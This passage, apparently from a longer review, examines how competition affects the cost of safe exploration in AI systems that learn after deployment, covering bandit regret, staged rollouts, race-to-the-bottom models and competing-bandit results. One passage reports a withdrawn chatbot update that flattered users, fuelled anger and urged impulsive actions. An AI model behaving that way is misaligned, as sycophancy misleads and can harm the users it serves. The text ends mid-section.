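# Competition and the cost of keeping AI systems safe while they learn in use

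## What it means for a system to learn safely while in use

Many commercial computer systems keep learning after release. An advertising system changes which ads it shows based on which ones people click. A coding assistant changes based on which of its suggestions programmers keep or delete. Some of this learning needs only the records of ordinary business. The rest requires exploration, which means trying an action whose result is uncertain in order to learn from it. Exploration in live use can do harm because it affects real customers, markets and traffic. Safe exploration is exploration kept within limits meant to prevent unacceptable harm or loss during learning. These limits usually slow learning, so a firm that adopts them may lose business to a rival that doesn't.

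Researchers study the underlying choice with a model called the multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines that look alike but pay differently. In the basic version, which Slivkins (2019) sets out in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, an algorithm has a fixed set of actions and a fixed number of rounds. In each round it takes one action and observes only that action's reward. It therefore has to divide its rounds between exploration, which means trying actions to learn about their rewards, and exploitation, which means taking the action that looks best so far.

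### A shop with two web pages

Suppose an online shop has used page A for years and knows that 5 in every 100 visitors who see it buy something. A designer has made a new page, B. If visitors saw B instead, 6 in every 100 would buy something, but nobody at the shop knows that. Page A is the shop's baseline policy, the trusted way of acting already in use, against which the shop compares any trial.

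Regret is the total reward lost over a period compared with always taking the best action. Slivkins writes it as R(T) = μ\*·T − Σ μ(aₜ), where T is the number of rounds, μ\* is the average reward of the best action, and μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the action taken in round t. If the shop shows page A to all of its next 100,000 visitors, it makes 5,000 sales instead of the 6,000 it could have made with page B, so its regret is 1,000 sales. Its accounts will not include this loss because it never ran page B.

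The shop could instead run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions. By the usual rule of thumb, the shop needs about 8,300 visitors on each page to reliably tell a 5 per cent purchase rate from a 6 per cent one. It loses about 83 sales among the visitors who see the worse page, and after the test everyone sees page B.

A greedy algorithm skips the test and always takes the action that currently looks best, without exploring on purpose. If it shows each page once and then follows the higher average, choosing at random when the averages are equal, one page will almost always make the first sale while the other still has none. The first page's average then stays above zero while the other's stays at zero, so the algorithm never shows the other page again. With these selling rates, the shop ends up on the worse page about 45 times in 100. *Bandit Social Learning with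 Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) gives a similar example and cites earlier proofs that such failures remain fairly likely even when the algorithm starts with many samples of each option.

A firm may still have good reason not to explore if its horizon is short. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, split the regret of greedy rules into two parts: a temporary loss while the algorithm is still sampling its options, and a lasting loss equal to the number of rounds, times the gap between the options, times the chance of settling on the worse one. For the shop with 100,000 visitors, the lasting loss is 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.45, or 450 sales, so the A/B test is well worth running. If the two pages are instead for a seasonal offer that only 10,000 people will see, the greedy rule loses about 45 sales on average. An even split loses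 50, and the season ends before the test can give a reliable answer. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues found that greedy rules with a small adjustment, which stops one unlucky start from ruling an option out, matched or beat leading methods that explore on purpose. A rival that may take the market next year could also shorten a firm's horizon.

### Three ways of learning after release

A continuously updated system never stops training. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, that reads users' actions as a stream and sends updated parameters to the live service at intervals of minutes. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform whose advertising system serves more than 400 million users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving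 Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, releases a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours and tests each version before release.

Periodic retraining leaves the model fixed between scheduled updates. *Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming* (2026) describes the typical industrial cycle, in which a firm collects a day's records, updates the model at the end of the day, and uses the updated model the next day. The streaming service behind *TubiFM* (2026) also retrains daily. OpenAI has updated ChatGPT less often. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year and trained the last one partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

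In a staged trial, engineers build a new version, show it to a small share of users, and increase the share if the results are good. Kuaishou gives each variant of its advertising model 5 per cent of traffic for seven days, as *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports.

Firms combine these methods. Kuaishou's system updates continuously, and its engineers also run staged trials. OpenAI retrains its model and then runs a small A/B test. The methods differ mainly in how long a firm has to notice a fault before it reaches all users, which may range from minutes to weeks. None of them requires exploration. A model retrained every night on records of the choices it already rates highest is learning from use, but it may be as greedy as the shop's algorithm. Much of the AI industry does not learn directly from use. *Online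 Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the dominant way of improving language models as offline training on human annotations and simulated tasks, which gains nothing from the model's work after release.

### Safeguards and how they slow learning

The most common safeguard is to send only a small share of traffic to the new version. If page B is broken, a shop that shows it to one visitor in ten loses little. However, a small share makes the test less precise. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, an account of testing at LinkedIn, note that the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(q(1−q)), where q is the new version's share of traffic, so the variance is smallest when traffic is split evenly. At a 10 per cent share, the shop needs about 46,000 visitors to match the precision of an even split with 16,600. If page B is worse by one sale per hundred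 visitors, the small share cuts the loss during the test from 83 sales to about 46. If page B is better by the same amount, some 41,500 people see the old page during the test, and the shop forgoes about 415 sales instead of 83.

This kind of caution can even increase the losses it is meant to limit. Xu and colleagues consider a change that lowers revenue by 1 per cent. Testing it on 10 per cent of users for two weeks would lose more money than testing it on 50 per cent for two days, and only the shorter trial would detect the harm. At the time, LinkedIn was running over 5,000 experiments a year, and the average experiment had four stages of about six days each.

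Firms can also limit how far performance may fall below a baseline. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) imagines a company that cannot afford to fall more than 10 per cent below its current revenue at any moment. Its manager faces a "chicken-and-egg problem" because the algorithm must explore to improve but may lose too much by exploring. The company must first use its existing page until it has earned enough to absorb possible losses, and those rounds teach it little. A firm can also set an exploration budget, the loss it will accept from exploration over a given period. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) turns such a budget into a release schedule. The firm sets a maximum loss and a tolerated chance of exceeding it. At each stage, the algorithm picks the largest group of users that keeps the chance of exceeding the remaining budget within that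 tolerance, so a lower tolerance slows the release.

When the danger is physical, the limit should be on harm rather than money. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) tolerate poor performance during learning but require safety throughout. Their method starts from a cautious policy and keeps a running total of safety cost, a number that represents danger or damage. Before each new action, the program adds a pessimistic forecast of the safety cost still to come if the cautious policy took over immediately afterwards. If the sum stays under a fixed limit, the machine tries the action; otherwise the cautious policy acts. The researchers prove that this respects the limit with high probability in every episode, assuming the cautious policy is itself safe. However, *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns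 that guarantees at every step may require more computation and make exploration overly conservative.

A simulator lets a system try out actions without exposing the public to them. Kuaishou's engineers found that exploring in live service could noticeably hurt performance, so they trained a second model to estimate what an ad would earn and let the system explore using those estimates instead. What the system learns this way is no better than the estimates. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues point out that in coding, a simulator can reproduce the computer quite well, but the person using it is much harder to imitate.

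Human supervisors can catch faults that no metric covers, but they work at human speed, and the number of trials they can watch depends on how many supervisors the firm employs. Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version, limits how long harm lasts but does not prevent it. When OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because the model had become too eager to please, the full rollback took about 24 hours. Rollback also discards whatever the withdrawn version had learned. ByteDance saves a recovery copy of its training system only once a day because copying a model of several terabytes takes substantial resources, and it accepts that a machine failure may erase a day's updates.

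### The costs and the firm's choices

Exploring safely can disadvantage a firm in four ways. The firm may lose reward during the trials, collect less data or less informative data, release improvements later, and have to pay for testers, simulators, monitoring and spare copies of the model. Studies that report a single figure often capture only one of these effects.

The reward lost in trials is a cost of exploring at all, and a good safeguard usually reduces it. Safeguards add to the other three costs. Measuring the cost of safety therefore requires comparing a firm that explores within limits with a similar firm that explores without them, because a comparison with a firm that never explores would also include the cost of learning. Delay is the hardest of the four to value because it depends on how fast the world changes. In search advertising, for example, *Long-History User Transformers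 for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) reports that a model six months out of date lost 3.40 points of its gain. The loss from a delay of a week or two would presumably be much smaller.

A firm can explore with safeguards, explore without them, or stop exploring. Competition could push it towards either of the last two. If the first firm to learn wins the customers, a firm may skip safeguards because they slow it down. If trials cost money now and rivals can copy what it learns, the firm may do better to stay with its baseline and watch what others find.

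"Less safety" and "less exploration" therefore need separate measures, one for how much harm a firm risks with each uncertain action and one for how many such actions it tries. A shop that stops testing will show no one a bad page, so it will seem the safest in the market by a count of incidents, but it will never find page B. Conversely, a firm that doubles its trials and keeps every safeguard may cause more harm in total while taking as much care as before.

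### Who can be harmed

In the web-page example, the harm falls on the firm, which loses sales and so has a strong reason to limit it. Customers can be harmed too. OpenAI's withdrawn update flattered users, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health. External harm falls on people other than the firm and the customers who chose it. On March 18, 2018, for example, an Uber self-driving car on a test drive killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) treats the case as a failure of safe exploration. The term fits only loosely, since the car was not trying out a doubtful manoeuvre in order to learn from it, but Uber was developing an unfinished system on a public road, and the woman had not chosen its product.

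When a firm calculates regret, it leaves out harm to outsiders. If a shop's system is rewarded for sales, a limit on lost sales protects only the shop. An injury to a stranger counts only if a law, a court, an insurer or the firm's own engineers require the calculation to include it. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues argued that systems that experiment on people autonomously raised urgent ethical questions because they were reaching transport and health care, on which whole populations depend.

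Three questions follow. The first is how large the cost of learning safely is in each of its four forms. The second is whether competition makes firms avoid that cost, either by dropping safeguards or by giving up exploration. Some hold that competition makes firms cut safety, others that it discourages risky learning, and others that safe learning costs too little to matter much. The third is who pays for the harm when firms do avoid the cost.

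## The view that rivalry makes firms cut safety

Many researchers, and some heads of AI companies, believe that competition reduces safety even when no firm wants an unsafe product. A firm working alone has reason to take its time, since an accident would destroy the value of its work. When a rival is close behind, each week of testing gives it a chance to finish first. Each firm therefore cuts its precautions a little, and its rivals respond by doing the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pressure on AI companies that delay a release for more testing.

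### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this argument into a model in *Racing to the Precipice*, and later researchers have extended it. They designed it for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but it also fits other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the losers never launch anything.

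A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. This can happen without ill will, since a firm that earns nothing unless it comes first also values a rival's success at 0. Capabilities run from 0 to μ, so μ determines how much capability matters. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if μ is 1 and very little if μ is 10.

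In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose all teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering its own by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. If it wins, it expects s, and if another team wins, it expects only s(1 − e). Winning is therefore worth se more than losing, and the cut brings an expected gain of εse/μ. The cut also makes the team's project more likely to fail if it does win. Since the team wins one race in n, this costs it ε/n. Cutting pays as long as the gain is larger than the cost. Every team faces the same choice, so they all keep cutting until the two are equal, at

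s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, cutting never pays and every team stays at full safety.

### Two firms that would both prefer safety

Suppose two firms have μ = 1 and e = 1. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.50. If one firm lowers its safety to 0.8, it wins 68 per cent of the time and succeeds in 80 per cent of those cases, so its expected payoff rises to 0.54 while its rival's falls to 0.32. The rival then does better by cutting its safety to 0.8 too, which gives each firm an expected payoff of 0.40. Each could again gain by going lower.

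The firms stop cutting safety at a level of 0.5. Each firm's expected payoff is then 0.25, half what it was at the start, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Neither firm would gain by returning to full safety alone, because with its rival still at 0.5 it would win only one race in eight and its expected payoff would fall to 0.125.

### Numbers, hostility and knowledge

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the gain from a small cut stays the same. Lower hostility makes it safer because losing hurts less. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

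| What the firms know | Two firms, e = 1 | Five firms, e = 1 | Two firms, e = 0.5 | Five firms, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column of the table, the danger is lowest when firms don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A firm that knows it is weak cuts safety heavily because it has little other hope of winning. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead. It can take full precautions when the runner-up is far behind, but must cut them when the runner-up is close. Adding firms can reduce the danger only when capability matters a great deal and each firm knows only its own, because a weak and reckless firm is then less likely to win.

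Some experimental evidence supports the prediction about weak competitors. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. The game rewarded risk-taking with speed, so it tests how people react to that reward, not how often real markets offer it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models rival states and finds that a laggard may instead hold back. When hostility between the two is moderate, or when the state that is behind has weak capabilities, that state uses a risky technology only if it first catches the leader.

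In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which is also about states, adds luck. Its model includes a number m, the race's decisiveness, which sets how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time when m is 1 and 73 per cent when m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also changes the effect of public knowledge about the rivals' positions. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close. In the paper's main simulation, public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only when m was above 6.

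Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This brings the model closer to products that learn in use, since even the losing firms' trials can do harm. Each firm then receives only part of the benefit of its own care, so they all take less care. Suppose no one knows anyone's capability and a firm gains nothing from a rival's success. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, both firms choose half the safety they would choose if only the winner's counted.

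### Cheaper safety can buy more speed

Better safety methods may not make AI systems safer when firms compete. Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe built a model in which a firm can trade safety against performance, and the research group Modeling Cooperation turned it into an interactive tool. In the model, a safety breakthrough makes a system safer at any level of performance. It also lets a firm increase performance at the old level of risk, and a firm with rivals has reason to do so. Suppose one in a hundred updates to a coding assistant breaks something, and a new test would halve that rate. The firm could keep its release schedule and halve the failures, or release faster until one update in a hundred fails again.

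Competition can cancel the whole safety gain. In rare versions of the model, total risk rises, but Modeling Cooperation considers the assumptions behind that result too restrictive to apply in practice. When firms already operate near the highest performance they can reach, the improvement reduces risk because they cannot easily turn it into more performance. The safety methods described in the previous section could have either effect. A firm with a faster rollback system might suffer shorter failures, or it might start running trials that it previously thought too dangerous.

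### Why firms may invest too little, and when they can cooperate

Customers, courts and regulators give most companies reasons to make safe products. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued that these reasons are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. The developer may not know either. Much of the harm falls on third parties, and a very large disaster could cost more than the company can pay. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think regulation and liability prevent a race to the bottom by making these companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

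Askell and colleagues then asked when two firms would both stay careful. Let p be the probability that a firm gives to its rival being careful. The firm should be careful too if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d,

where a is its payoff if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone cuts safety, and d if both cut. Cooperation therefore becomes more likely when firms trust each other more, gain more from shared care, lose less if a rival betrays them, gain less by betraying the rival, and lose more if everyone cuts.

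The two-firm race supplies numbers for this test:

| | a: both careful | b: careful alone | c: cuts alone | d: both cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cut, to 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Large cut, to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

If the only alternative to full safety were the large cut, a firm would stay careful as long as it thought its rival was at least two-thirds likely to do the same. But a firm gains from the small cut whatever its rival does, so it would make that cut even if it were sure its rival would stay careful. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this. In this example, the description fits small cuts but not large ones. Small cuts are also the hardest for a rival to see, which makes cooperation more difficult.

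The two firms have more reason to stay careful if they run this race repeatedly and each can see the other's safety level after every round. A firm that cuts safety gains about 0.04 once. If its rival responds by permanently dropping to 0.5, the firm loses 0.25 in every later round. Staying careful is the better choice if the firm values the next round at more than about 15 per cent of the present one. Few firms are more short-sighted than that, so the main difficulty in such a market would be seeing what rivals do.

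*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms can each develop at any speed, or pause, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one example, if racing would lead to disaster at a rate below 0.5 per unit of time, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. Above 1.0, constant racing is not stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while. Between the two rates, both racing and restraint are stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. At a rate of 0.9, a leader whose rival never slows down earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit if it keeps racing, and 0.3396 if it slows down. Firms therefore have the least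 reason to hold back when the risk to their own profits is small.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms can hide their progress until release, one can build a lead before the other reacts, and in part of the middle range they keep to the safe pace only if this delay is short. Distrust can have a similar effect. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that if each firm strongly doubts that its rival will behave rationally, both race until disaster strikes.

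Recent models differ somewhat on what one careful firm can achieve. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. In the model, with enough competitors, firms race even when the expected value of winning is negative, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. According to the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), where two of the three researchers work, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its rivals to slow down as well.

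Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about acting alone. In Gan's main example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts. A common rule would stretch this to 69 months, but if only one laboratory follows it, the others slow down only part of the way. Gan set the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into research. The figures therefore describe a race of that intensity and are not evidence that one is under way. Gan also holds safety effort fixed and lets laboratories choose only their speed, so the added danger comes from taking risky steps before safety research has caught up rather than from spending less on safety.

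Some industries have regulated themselves. Askell and colleagues compare the inspection body run by American nuclear operators, which most observers consider a success, with the chemical industry's weaker Responsible Care programme. They suggest that the nuclear body works better because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties. Competition law may limit such arrangements between AI companies, as a later section discusses.

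### Products that learn gradually from their users

Competition between shopping sites or chatbots that improve a little every week differs from the race model in several ways, most obviously because it has no finish line. Askell and colleagues expect some pressure to cut safety to remain in a "perpetual" race, where firms compete to stay ahead, if being early brings at least a moderate advantage and no leader is secure. But if a slightly better product wins only slightly more customers, the race is not very decisive and a firm gains little from a small cut in safety. The pressure would be stronger if early users supplied data that improved the product and so attracted more users, since a small lead could then become permanent.

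Repeated competition also gives customers time to respond. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models development in rounds, with firms sharing a fixed market benefit in proportion to their speed. A firm that ignores safety may be found out, and customers then reject its product, so it earns nothing in that round. If ignoring safety doubles a firm's speed, it takes two-thirds of the benefit against a careful rival, instead of half, when it isn't caught. Leaving aside the direct cost of precautions and any final prize, the firm earns more on average by ignoring safety only if the chance of being caught is below one in four.

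Harm to outsiders strengthens the case for the race view. In the original model, the winner loses everything in a disaster. If other people bear part of the loss, so that the winner in the two-firm example keeps a fifth of the prize, the safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If the winner keeps a third, neither firm takes any precautions. This argument hardly applies to the shop's web pages, but it does to self-driving cars and to the software courts use to assess defendants before trial, whose errors harm the defendants and not the buyer.

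Rivals can try each of a firm's public releases, and users may complain about a bad one within days. It is harder for rivals to see how many users received an untested version, how large a loss the firm was prepared to accept, or which checks it skipped. If a firm shows a faulty version to one user in twenty, its rivals may never find out. The assumption that a firm's safety is hidden from its rivals therefore holds better for exploration than for finished releases.

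Competition can also increase spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies a language model and several firms that compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally leads the sellers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it does not receive the full benefit of its spending. If the supplier also updates the model from users' data, careful sellers may not be enough to make the learning safe.

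Being first may also be worth less than the race model assumes. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants can use the leader's research, know more about the market and face clearer rules. They cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of moving first. Where they do, a firm has little reason to cut safety for speed and may prefer to let a rival run the risky trials.

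## The view that rivalry punishes risky learning

A firm can also lose customers by running a risky trial. If a search engine tests a new way of ranking pages and the results get worse, some users will switch to a rival. The engine then loses the revenue from those users and the data it would have learned from. On this view, competition limits exploration, discouraging useful trials along with reckless ones.

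### Two firms with the same problem

Mansour, Slivkins and Wu (2017), in *Competing bandits*, turned this argument into a model, and Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020), in *Competing Bandits*, combined the theory with simulations. Two firms face the same multi-armed bandit problem. Users arrive one at a time, and each picks a firm. The firm takes an action, such as showing a list of search results, and the user is either satisfied (a reward of 1) or not (0). Only the chosen firm sees the result, so a firm without users learns nothing. Each firm wants as many users as possible and commits to a learning algorithm before the first one arrives. Users don't know how earlier users fared, but they know both algorithms and how many users came before them, and they share the firms' initial beliefs about the actions. They can therefore work out what reward to expect from each firm.

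Suppose both firms have an old page layout that satisfies 60 per cent of users, and a new one that is equally likely to satisfy 80 per cent or 30 per cent. The new layout's expected rate is 55 per cent, so a greedy algorithm never tries it. A firm with 1,000 users and no rivals would do better to test the new layout on the first 20, which is nearly always enough to tell 80 per cent from 30. On average it would satisfy nearly 700 users, compared with 600 if it kept the old layout.

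Suppose that one firm is greedy and its rival plans to run this test. The first user expects 60 per cent from the greedy firm and 55 per cent from its rival, so they choose the greedy firm. Every later user makes the same comparison, so the exploring firm never gets the 20 users it needs. Delaying the test doesn't help. If the exploring firm plans to try the new layout on its tenth user, the market's first nine users see no difference between the firms and choose at random. The market's tenth user might also be the exploring firm's tenth, which makes that firm look slightly worse, so this user and all later ones choose the greedy firm.

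The first step of the general proof is that any other algorithm must offer a lower expected reward when it first departs from the greedy one. The second is what Aridor and colleagues call the "sudden-death" property. Once a user strictly prefers the greedy firm, that firm gains data and looks at least as good to the next user, while its rival gains none and looks the same. The greedy firm therefore gets, on average, at least half the users until its rival could first depart from greedy behaviour, and all of them afterwards. Being greedy is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the rival does, so both firms choose it. In the example, their users never find out about the new layout.

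A small advantage in reputation can change this result. If users who expect the same reward from both firms even slightly favor one, that firm can win all but the first few users. It only has to start greedily and then keep its expected service from getting worse, which leaves it some room to explore later.

### When some users do not compare

Users may also choose out of habit or indifference. If a fixed share of them choose at random, an exploring firm always has some users to learn from and can eventually overtake a greedy rival. Aridor and colleagues proved that a firm with a sufficiently better algorithm then wins every user who compares the firms.

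However, "sufficiently better" is a demanding condition. If one user in ten chooses at random, the better algorithm must lose less than half as much reward per user after serving 25 users as its rival loses after serving 1,000, and the same must hold at all larger scales. Suppose the reward lost per user falls as 1/√n for one algorithm and as 1/∛n for the other, where n is the number of users served. The first learns much faster in the long run, but it meets the condition only from about the four-millionth user. It may win earlier, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

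A firm can also beat a rival that has a good algorithm by copying the algorithm but taking the greedy action, say, one time in ten. When the rival first explores, the copy has a slightly higher expected reward, so the firm using it wins all the users who compare the two. That firm learns less from each user but has many more users. A better algorithm can therefore lose to one that learns more slowly, and there is often no stable pair of algorithms for the two firms.

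In a third version of the model, a firm's chance of attracting a user rises smoothly with its advantage, so a firm that falls slightly behind loses only a few users. An algorithm needs only a modest advantage to do better than its rival, but it gains less because both firms typically end up with about half the market. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) adds loyalty to a similar model by having users sometimes choose the platform they have always preferred, whatever its quality. Loyal users would give a firm a steady supply of data, but mostly about people who already like it.

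### The death spiral

Real users rarely know which learning algorithm a firm uses, so in their simulations Aridor and colleagues gave each firm a reputation score, the average reward of its last 100 users. Each new user chose the firm with the higher score. Each firm had ten possible actions. After a "warm start" in which each served some users without competition, the two firms competed for 2,000 users. The researchers repeated each contest with 1,000 different sets of success rates for the actions.

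They compared three algorithms. One was greedy, and another was greedy except that it took a random action 5 per cent of the time. The third, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible success rate for each action from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. It explores a lot when it is uncertain and less as it learns. Without competition, Thompson sampling performed best in the long run and the greedy algorithm worst. Against a greedy rival, its average market share depended on the environment and the warm start:

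| Success rates of the ten actions | Warm start of 20 users | 250 users | 500 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many very high or very low | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Spread evenly from 25% to 75% | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| One at 70%, nine at 50% | 68% | 62% | 65% |

With a short warm start, the better algorithm lost in two of the three environments. Exploration lowered its score, so fewer users chose it. With less data than its rival, its service fell further behind and it lost more users. The researchers call this a "death spiral". In the first environment, with a warm start of 20, the last switch between firms came on average after 68 of the 2,000 users. In at least half of the runs, one firm won every user from the start of competition.

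In the third environment, by contrast, no action was much worse than the others, so exploration did little damage to the firm's reputation and Thompson sampling won even with a short warm start. The case against exploring is therefore strongest when a trial can go badly wrong in a way that users notice. Exploring is also less risky for firms that can learn before they face rivals, perhaps from a simulator or a group of volunteers, because this is like having a longer warm start.

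Users who chose at random also helped Thompson sampling compete with the greedy algorithm, but slowly. In the first environment with a warm start of 20, when one user in ten chose at random, Thompson sampling's share was 43 per cent after 2,000 users, 66 per cent after 5,000 and 76 per cent after 10,000. Without random users it stayed at about 30 per cent.

### A head start and the inverted U

A firm that enters the market early can explore without losing users to a rival. Aridor and colleagues gave one firm 200 extra users before its competitor arrived. In the environment with many very good and very bad actions, a greedy newcomer won 30 per cent of the remaining users from a greedy incumbent, but only 12 per cent from an incumbent using Thompson sampling. A newcomer that also used Thompson sampling won 0.3 per cent. The incumbent therefore did best by exploring and the newcomer by being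 greedy.

The incumbent's head start gave it both data and a reputation. When the researchers removed the reputation and kept the data, the greedy newcomer won 15 per cent of users from an incumbent using Thompson sampling. When they removed the data and kept the reputation, the newcomer won 34 per cent. The data therefore helped an incumbent that explores well more than the reputation did. Users also did better with an early entrant than when both firms started together and chose to be greedy. Adding more greedy firms did not help users and sometimes made them worse off.

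The researchers describe their overall result as an inverted U, with firms exploring best at intermediate levels of competition. If every user compares firms carefully, a firm that explores loses too many of them. If users choose entirely at random, better service attracts no one, so a firm that wants only market share has no reason to improve. Economists have discussed a similar relationship between competition and innovation since Joseph Schumpeter's work in 1942. In most of their models, innovation is expensive, but here a better algorithm can hurt a firm even if it costs nothing to develop.

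The evidence is weaker at the low-competition end of the curve. In the simulations, the researchers assumed that a monopolist would use the greedy algorithm because it is easier to run. But the online shop in the first section earns money from sales, not visits, so it would have reason to explore even without rivals. Aridor and colleagues acknowledge that a monopolist whose interests match its users' would choose the best algorithm available. Its users might then do better than under competition, which divides the data between firms. For firms like the shop, exploration may only fall as competition increases.

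The model also leaves out prices. A firm could offer early users a discount for putting up with its trials, which might prevent a death spiral. And the model assumes that the actions' success rates never change, so an incumbent's early discoveries stay useful forever. In a changing market, both firms would have to keep exploring.

### Rivals who watch and copy

Competition can discourage exploration even when no customers leave. *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation* (Brânzei and Peres, 2019) studies two players who repeatedly choose between a predictable option with a known success rate p and a risky option with an unknown one. Each player sees the other's choices but not their results. In the competitive version, each player tries to maximise their own total reward minus the other's, as two firms might in a market of fixed size.

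A single player may try the risky option even if its expected success rate, m, is below p, because they can keep using it if it turns out to be better. The value of p at which this stops being worthwhile is called the Gittins index, g. Brânzei and Peres proved that competing players stop exploring at a lower value of p, which is at most

(βm + g)/(1 + β),

where β is the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. For very patient players, β is close to 1 and this limit is halfway between m and g.

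The proof relies on copying. Suppose Bob stays with the predictable option until Alice tries the risky one, waits one more round, and then repeats whatever she did in the round before. Alice gives up some reward to explore, but if she finds something good, Bob soon uses it too. When p is above the limit, her short lead is worth less than the reward she gave up, so neither player wants to explore first.

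The difference can be large. Suppose every success rate for the risky option is equally likely, so m is 0.5. A sufficiently patient player acting alone would try it even if the predictable option succeeded 99 times in 100. Two competitors never try it if the predictable option's success rate is above 2 − √2, or about 0.586. But very patient competitors still explore whenever that rate is below 5/9, or about 0.556, while a greedy player would explore only if it were below 0.5.

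If each player could also see the other's rewards, exploration would give neither an advantage, and both would do best to be greedy. But if the players cared only about their own rewards and not about beating each other, at least one would explore whenever a single player would. Copying should therefore deter exploration most where firms compete for a fixed number of customers and can easily see what works for their rivals. A rival can copy a new page layout by looking at it, but a model trained on private data may be much harder to copy.

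### Users who come back

In the competing bandits model, each user arrives only once, so they may get a worse result when the firm experiments and never benefit from what it learns. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?*, instead modelled a user who keeps returning and can switch freely between two services, such as YouTube and TikTok. Each service can recommend mass-market content, which everyone likes equally, or niche content, which the user likes more if the service has guessed their taste correctly. The service learns about that taste only when it recommends niche content.

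In one of the paper's examples, the user likes mass-market content 70 per cent of the time, niche content that fits their taste 80 per cent of the time, and niche content that doesn't fit 20 per cent of the time. A greedy service recommends niche content only if it is at least 83 per cent sure of the user's taste, since 0.83 × 80 + 0.17 × 20 is about 70. A monopolist that plans ahead explores more. If its discount rate, which measures how quickly future rewards lose value, is 1, the paper's formula gives it a threshold of 64 per cent.

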